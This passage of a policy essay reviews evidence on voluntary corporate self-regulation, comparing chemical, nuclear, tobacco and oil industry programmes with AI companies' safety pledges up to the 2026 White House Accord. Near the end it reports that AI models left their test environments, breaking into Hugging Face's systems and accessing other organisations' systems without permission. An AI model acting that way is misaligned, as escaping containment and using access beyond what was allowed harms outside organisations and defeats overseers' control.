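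If that is right, the easiest way for an industry to protect itself is for every company to join a promise that requires little of them. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, describes the resulting protection as a shield that all the members share. No member falls behind its rivals, because they all do the same small amount.

A later paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023), found much less of an effect in two experiments with more than 2,800 people, in samples meant to represent the US population. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some participants learned that the company supported a bottle-deposit bill, some learned that it opposed the bill, and the rest learned nothing about its position. The pledges improved people's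 opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company better at persuading people for or against it.

The other experiment was about neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees and the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. To make opinions as easy to change as possible, Kim and colleagues used marketing material from Walmart, added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when they compared separate groups and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after.

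They also repeated the original test, in which a whole industry takes part, and found no effect across the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a result that was only marginally significant.

The effect on the general public is probably small, though it may not be zero everywhere, since *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports the effect in its title. But Kim and colleagues didn't test activists or officials, and they acknowledge that voluntary efforts might still make a company more credible when it lobbies regulators directly. On a subject as technical as frontier AI, the views of a few dozen officials may matter more than a small shift among voters, so Malhotra and colleagues' results for activists and officials are the more worrying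 part of their study.

People's own green investments don't seem to weaken their support for laws either. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, then measured political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation and may have increased it slightly, and a British replication gave similar results. An earlier version, *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), had a sample of 2,051 and found that participants seemed to overestimate how much the fund achieved, but this did not make them give up on the law. Investing in a fund is different from hearing a company's promise, so this is only indirect evidence about pledges.

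Exposing an empty promise may not produce a law. Kolcava gave 2,112 Swiss adults one of three texts: a neutral text, a text about companies' voluntary environmental measures, or the text about those measures followed by an accusation that the companies had exaggerated them (greenwashing). Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of the measures' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. Yet it had no significant effect on support for legal limits on the products concerned. Support for compulsory reporting was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read about the measures without the accusation. Some people may already have supported regulation so strongly that the accusation could hardly increase their support.

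### What does the public want for AI?

Americans already favour legal rules for AI. In a poll for YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), half of US adults wanted much more regulation of AI and another 21 percent wanted somewhat more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but other researchers have found a similar preference. In a seven-country experiment for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents on average favoured government over private authority, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

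These surveys don't test whether an AI company's pledge changes what people want. A pledge might lower demand for a law by making people trust the company, but the evidence for that is weak. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the link depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Researchers could test a pledge's effect directly by showing a real safety pledge to a random half of participants and then asking everyone about a real bill. The most useful participants would be legislators and their staff.

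### A reputation shared with rivals

One company's accident can damage a whole industry, as American nuclear operators learned after Three Mile Island. This gives companies a reason to agree on common standards, share safety findings and pressure careless rivals. It should make them most concerned about accidents the public would notice.

Free-riding weakens this motive. Suppose a precaution costs one company $3 million and protects the reputations of five companies, including its own, by $1 million each. The industry gains $5 million, but the company that pays gains only $1 million, so it would rather leave the precaution to the others. The motive also weakens if the public can tell the companies apart, because a careful company may then gain customers from a rival's accident.

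Ruohao Zhang, first author of research described by Penn State, says attention from the media and campaign groups may be enough to stop companies from free-riding in voluntary pollution programmes. In AI, members of the Frontier Model Forum tended to score well in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), though more careful companies may have been more likely to join.

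### Customers and staff

A company that wants to attract customers should choose visible precautions and advertise them. Like demand for safer products in general, this mostly protects the customers themselves, and it stops working when they care more about getting a cheaper or more capable product. In a Stanford GSB article, Malhotra (2019) notes evidence that consumers are sensitive to price and don't care much about corporate responsibility.

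Breaking a promise may hurt a company more than never making one. In C2ES's *Climate Attitudes Survey Report* (2026), 71 percent of US voters called it opportunistic or simply wrong for companies to step back from climate commitments under political pressure. But people who say this to a pollster may not change what they buy.

Employees can judge a company's conduct better than customers can, and skilled AI researchers are expensive to replace. A company that wants to keep them has reason to fund safety teams, let them publish and take internal objections seriously. Employees have much less influence if they have no more careful rival to join, or if leaving would mean giving up valuable shares.

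### Lawsuits and inspections

*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) lists avoiding future liability among the reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily. A company with this motive would probably focus on harms that a court could trace to it. It would probably also keep records and follow the industry's usual precautions, so that it could show it wasn't negligent.

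Fear of liability becomes a weaker motive once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. It can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, because an internal memo about the danger could become evidence against the company.

Innes and Sam also mention that companies may limit themselves in the hope of attracting fewer inspections. That makes sense for a chemical plant that inspectors visit regularly, but it gives an AI developer little reason for restraint in places where nobody inspects its models.

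### Writing the first draft of the law

A company that expects regulation may adopt rules early so that legislators copy them. It can then comply cheaply while its competitors catch up. If a standard would cost a start-up 6 units to meet, but would cost an established developer only 1 because it already follows most of the standard, making it compulsory gives the established developer a cost advantage of 5. Innes and Sam also list this motive, which they call raising rivals' costs.

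Such a company would probably publish detailed rules, promote them as a model and support bills that resemble them. It would probably not support a bill that required much more than the company already does.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* that OpenAI's calls for regulation follow this pattern. She says they always come with a qualifier, such as limiting the rules to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold, which leaves out products already on sale. A defender could reply that the most capable models pose the worst dangers and that a threshold spares small companies. A self-interested company and a public-spirited one could both choose the same threshold, so readers can't infer a company's motive from the wording of its proposal.

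Many Americans suspect self-interest. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent of US adults thought AI companies' proposed rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent thought they were meant to do both equally, and a third weren't sure.

### Sincere concern

Some executives may limit their companies because they believe the danger is real. These executives would probably take precautions that outsiders can't see, pay for safety work that brings no commercial benefit, and keep doing both after public attention has moved on. They would probably also welcome a law that binds them along with everyone else.

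Sincere concern about the risks doesn't guarantee restraint. Investors may replace a chief executive who gives up too much revenue. A sincere leader may also race because of the danger, believing that the world is safest if the most careful company wins. An outsider would struggle to tell that leader from one who only wanted to win.

### Can a voluntary rule lead to a binding one?

Defenders of voluntary rules argue that companies learn from them which precautions are practical, and that legislators can then require those precautions of everyone. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires the largest developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several had already written voluntarily.

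The forestalling example can also show how voluntary measures might help to produce a law. The company's measures reduced what the law would add from 12 to 3, too little to justify a campaign costing 4. But the same measures might make the campaign cheaper. The company has already paid part of the cost of complying, so it has less reason to fight, and it can no longer argue that the rules are impossible to follow. If this reduces the cost of the campaign from 4 to 2, citizens will campaign for the remaining 3.

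Kim and colleagues found signs of both effects in their Walmart experiment. Participants who read about the company's efforts thought it less likely to oppose regulation, and this belief was associated with more support for a law. They also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues also mention earlier research in which individual companies' commitments moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives.

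Timing can help distinguish the two accounts. If companies are trying to forestall regulation, they should make promises as a bill gains support and weaken them after it fails. Boston University's *Falling confidence that American businesses will help stop climate change, survey says* describes 2022 and 2023 as a high point for corporate climate pledges, at a time of growing public concern. That fits the forestalling account, but concern could also have changed executives' minds. Companies' private statements to legislators would be stronger evidence, because they could show whether companies offered their pledges as a reason to pass a law or as a reason not to.

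Even support for a law isn't decisive, because a company can back a weak law to avoid a strong one. Suppose the weak law is worth 5 to citizens, the strong one is worth 12, and a campaign for the strong one costs 4. Citizens would gain 8 by campaigning for the strong law from the start. But if the weak law passes first and legislators consider the matter closed, a second campaign might cost 8. The strong law would add only 7, so citizens will stop at 5. But the weak law might also create an agency and reporting duties that expose the remaining dangers and make the next campaign cheaper. To tell which has happened, researchers would have to follow the next bill as well as the first.

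## What happened when other hazardous industries regulated themselves?

AI developers have been making safety promises for only a few years, but some older industries have records going back decades. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators each set up a self-regulation programme after a disaster, and the nuclear programme seems to have worked far better. Cigarette makers promised to investigate the dangers of smoking, then spent decades denying them. Exxon made no comparable promise about climate change, but its papers show that it accurately forecast a harm it publicly called uncertain.

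### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990 (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

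The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

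King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions each plant had to report by law. Members owned about a third of the plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what was normal for a plant of its size and industry.

Companies that joined the code were dirtier than their peers at the start and improved more slowly afterwards. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. Because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, a trade association could easily have credited the code with the reduction.

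This doesn't prove that joining made a company worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. In a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990.

Companies that chose to join may also have differed from the rest in ways the data don't record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the company. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although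 nothing has changed there, so researchers can estimate the programme's effect from later changes in that plant's pollution. The estimate would be misleading if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The published study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants in the programme released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so membership offset roughly four years of progress. The earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no effect on average in most analyses and increases of 7 to 9 percent in several. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

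An industry code could increase pollution by hiding the worst companies, an effect that King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen. If clean and dirty companies belong to the same programme, campaigners find it harder to tell which ones to pressure, so the dirty companies have less reason to improve.

The programme has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. One possible reason the code helped with accidents but not with pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and endangers its own staff, while most of the harm from routine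 emissions falls on other people.

In its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Independent certification of the main programme became compulsory in 2005. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

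Later studies give less reason to think that third-party certification reduced pollution or accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But certification can't achieve much if the certifier only confirms that a company has a system for managing pollution, without requiring it to pollute less.

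### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Because these companies shared a reputation, the best-known history of the institute, by Rees (1994), is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies and described in 2011 how it worked. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other nuclear companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing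 their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined training and habits as well as equipment. The institute matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, the institute's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain why during the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no site had scored that badly since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference attendees, the institute named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

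This gave chief executives a personal reason to pay attention. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

Nuclear operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which also charged lower premiums for sites with good grades. If an operator had left the institute, the insurer's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the operator's cover. Operators now let the insurer have copies of the institute's evaluation reports, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The insurance covers damage to the plant, while federal law limits what an operator owes to others.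 The premiums therefore protect the public only because the precautions that prevent serious damage to a reactor also prevent a release of radiation.

The institute could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them despite more than two years of pressure from other operators, until the inspectors' concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

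Safety improved a great deal over these decades. By 2011 reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the National Commission reported that collective radiation accident rates were a sixth of their level in the 1980s. It is hard to establish how much of this the institute achieved. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but not in the nuclear industry, because every operator joined the institute. The institute also arrived at the same time as tougher regulation, since the presidential commission on Three Mile Island had called for strict new federal standards.

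Commercial incentives also contributed. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. Both kinds of operator belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so membership cannot explain the difference. An independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that has shut down, which gives it a direct reason to prevent faults. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives utility teams most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

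The institute's visits did not prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaks had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, called this the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. The NRC had also let the plant delay shutting down for an inspection. James Ellis, who headed the institute, described self-regulation in a presentation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

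The institute probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, since it spread good practice and helped to remove bad managers, but nobody can say how much. Outsiders also have to take much of its work on trust because it keeps grades and reports confidential, arguing that staff speak frankly only if they know nobody will misuse what they say. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether the institute can be impartial when the industry pays for it. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports that doubt.

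### Tobacco: research in place of restraint

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' scientists had read them. That February Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link for heavy, prolonged smoking. In December the heads of the leading American companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to plan a joint response.

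On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They said a scientist of national repute would run the committee, with advice from scientists outside the industry.

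The tobacco industry's research committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, funded real science and looked on paper like serious self-regulation. But much of the work concerned the general biology of cancer rather than the effects of smoking, and the companies' lawyers picked some projects for their value in court. For decades the companies could cite the research as a sign that the question of whether smoking was harmful was still open.

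Lawsuits and leaks later exposed what tobacco companies had said in private. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company's business was selling "an addictive drug". A 1969 document from the same company included the words "Doubt is our product." Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

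In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to close the industry's research council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that cigarette makers had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

Most of tobacco's victims were customers, so the harm to them was not strictly an external risk, although other people also breathed the smoke. Addiction made it hard for customers to protect themselves by quitting, and the industry's public statements made quitting seem less urgent.

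### Oil: accurate forecasts and public doubt

Climate change harms people whether or not they buy oil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the forecasts that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. They judged 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts accurate, depending on the test. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists were forecasting. The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

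In public the company stressed doubt, and in 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that the company mostly accepted human-caused warming in its research papers and internal documents but mostly expressed doubt about it in its paid newspaper columns.

ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. It quoted a New York judge who found in 2019 that its executives and employees were committed to doing their jobs rigorously. That ruling is a weak defence because the case was about whether the company had misled investors over how it accounted for future climate costs. The company's stronger argument is that its scientists published much of their work, which cigarette makers did not do with their most damaging findings. The 2023 study also can't show what executives believed when they approved the advertisements, because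 it compares forecasts only with later temperatures.

Exxon's statements on climate were a failure of disclosure more than of self-regulation, but the oil industry did ask the government to rely on voluntary rules for drilling safety. The American Petroleum Institute, its main trade association, spent years resisting a requirement that every offshore operator have a full safety management system, and promoted its own recommended practices instead. The National Commission points out that many of the companies already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada. The United States made them compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, almost two decades after Britain did.

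### Why did the nuclear programme do better?

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Tobacco | Oil and climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties within the industry | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | None | None |
| Outside inspection | Certification from 2005 | Other operators, insurer and regulator | None | None |
| Credible threat of law | Present, but distant from the code | A regulator that could close a plant | Weak for decades | Weak |
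| Few companies | No: about 1,500, with 130 to 160 members | Yes: 26 in 2011, now 22 | Yes | No |
| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Very strong | No single accident | No single accident |

King's article for Tuck School of Business says that effective programmes draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and evaluate compliance impartially. The nuclear institute did both, while the chemical code originally let companies evaluate themselves. But nuclear power met all five conditions in the table, so the comparison can't show which mattered most or whether one alone would have been enough.

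Cases where the state stepped back give more direct evidence on the threat of law. In 2004 America's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities opposed rules on toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. These two cases show how much damage a failure can cause, but not how often such schemes fail, because the National Commission chose them as warnings.

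Having few companies in an industry helps self-regulation only if those companies want the right thing. Small numbers made it easier for nuclear operators to monitor each other, but also for cigarette makers to agree on a common story.

A more basic difference is whether a company could become safer and still sell its product. Nuclear operators could, because a well-run reactor breaks down less often and produces more electricity. Cigarette makers had no safe version of their product, so the evidence of harm threatened their whole business. Exxon was in a similar position because a serious response to its scientists' forecasts would eventually have meant selling less oil.

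### Does AI development meet these conditions?

AI development meets the condition of having few companies, because only a handful train the most capable models. But every company that runs a reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), while a code among American AI developers would not bind foreign ones.

AI companies share the consequences of an accident only to some extent, since one short of a disaster might send customers to a rival. Nuclear operators also founded their institute after an accident had frightened them. AI companies would have to found theirs before one, and if the worst forecasts are right, the first major accident could be too large to learn from.

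Inspection by rivals would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. When INPO began, government regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so their engineers had little to lose by sharing what they knew. An engineer who spent two weeks inside a competing AI laboratory could learn valuable secrets. Michael Bromwich, who directed the US offshore drilling regulator, raised the same worry about inspections of oil rigs. It may be possible to overcome this obstacle, because nuclear operators in some regions now compete and still share safety information. An AI institute could also rely on permanent inspectors who don't return to a rival, though it would have to pay them enough to compete with the laboratories.

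AI developers also face weaker government oversight than nuclear operators do. American companies need a federal licence to run a reactor but have developed frontier AI without one. The European Union's AI Office is closer in role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because it can enforce binding rules on the most capable models. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can impose for breaking a joint code, so AI developers would also find it hard to punish each other.

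Some safety precautions are better for business than others. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, so AI companies could cooperate on this, much as nuclear operators cooperated on reliability. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations never had to persuade its members to generate less electricity, so its success is little evidence of whether AI companies would agree to slow development.

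AI companies also lack an agreed measure of danger. Nuclear engineers knew what a meltdown was and could count warning signs such as emergency shutdowns, but AI researchers still disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and which test results would warn of them. This makes it harder to grade a developer fairly or to accuse one of bad faith. The case against smoking rested on deaths that had already happened, but an AI catastrophe is still a forecast, which a company may sincerely doubt.

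Another weakness in the comparison with tobacco is that several AI developers publicise the dangers themselves. The warnings of catastrophe from Anthropic's Dario Amodei are the opposite of what cigarette makers told Congress. But a general warning about the future does a company much less harm than admitting that a model already on sale failed a particular test. The tobacco and Exxon papers were revealing because outsiders could use them to compare what a company had found with what it told the public about the same risk. A fair test of AI developers would make the same comparison for each model.

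## What have AI companies promised governments, and have they kept it?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have promised governments that they would test their models, secure them and let outsiders check their safeguards. No law required these promises. Researchers have compared the earlier promises with what the companies published. The newest promise, the White House Accord of September 2026, sets its first deadlines for December 31.

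### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that President Joe Biden's administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had signed too, which brought the total to 16.

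The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. They would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's safeguards. The other four commitments were to help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

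The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company that stayed behind the leader might never build a model that was covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until laws on the same issues took effect, but the government created no way to monitor whether they did.

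### How much had the companies done by the end of 2024?

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the pledge. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

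The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13 percent, or about four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, but the commitment also covered unreleased weights.

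A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its commitment, so a company that kept it without publishing evidence scored the same as one that broke it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves get past them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Compliance could therefore be higher than the scores suggest, but it could also be lower, because the researchers had to accept what companies wrote about themselves.

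Some of the promises were almost too vague to break. For example, companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have done this by slightly raising those teams' budget.

The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that didn't sign. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023, and it didn't promise the White House this kind of testing until four months later. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report on each commitment, perhaps after six months, and to say whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

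### The Seoul commitments

The next major pledge was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set limits on the risk the company would accept. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below those limits.

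The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a partial check on this pledge, although its purpose is broader. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a company survey, and organised it into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

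Anthropic ranked first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The bottom three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received failing grades. On existential safety, which concerns how a company would keep control of far more capable systems, no company scored above a C- and most received a D or worse.

Two of the companies in the index appear to have missed the Seoul deadline by more than a year. Z.ai still had no published framework, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks, but some lacked measurable limits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. xAI kept the promise to publish, but its framework does not meet the promise to hold back a dangerous model because no procedure connected a breached limit to a decision about release.

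The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some had made pausing conditional on what their competitors did. This weakens the Seoul promise too, because each company sets its own limits and can still say it has kept its word after raising a limit or adding an exception for when a rival is ahead.

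The institute's views may have made the grades harsher. It chose the reviewers, and at least one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The finding about weakened pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

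### Government testing in 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations. The companies' 2023 commitments remained in place. In May 2026 the standards agency NIST announced that a task force from several agencies would evaluate the most advanced models before their release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls this a sharp reversal by the administration.

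*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating, both to get cyber defence tools to the people who needed them and because they saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures. The second reason is an unusually open acknowledgement that they were trying to forestall regulation.

On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had set the period at 90 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change the industry's latest victory in its effort to avoid heavier oversight. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out that the order creates no licensing or approval requirement, so a company could release a model even if the reviewers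 found something alarming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026).

Three weeks later, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review but Meta was not, so the White House publicly urged it to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A government can put more pressure on a company that stays out than an industry association can. But the testing framework that followed in August remained unpublished, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the companies agreed to or whether they have done it.

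### What does the White House Accord require?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had gone outside their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

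On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not among the six.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the Accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses whether the safeguards work as claimed. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and ensures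 that the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also does not specify in detail what an auditor must test, and there is no common auditor, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. They need not publish what their auditors find, and the Accord does not limit how fast they may develop AI, which is why Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

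The Accord fixes some of the faults that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It calls for specific things, such as a board committee, that a company either has or doesn't have. It also has an outsider check the company's claims, though the findings may never be made public. The Accord's four layers don't mention protecting model weights, the 2023 commitment with the least public evidence of compliance.

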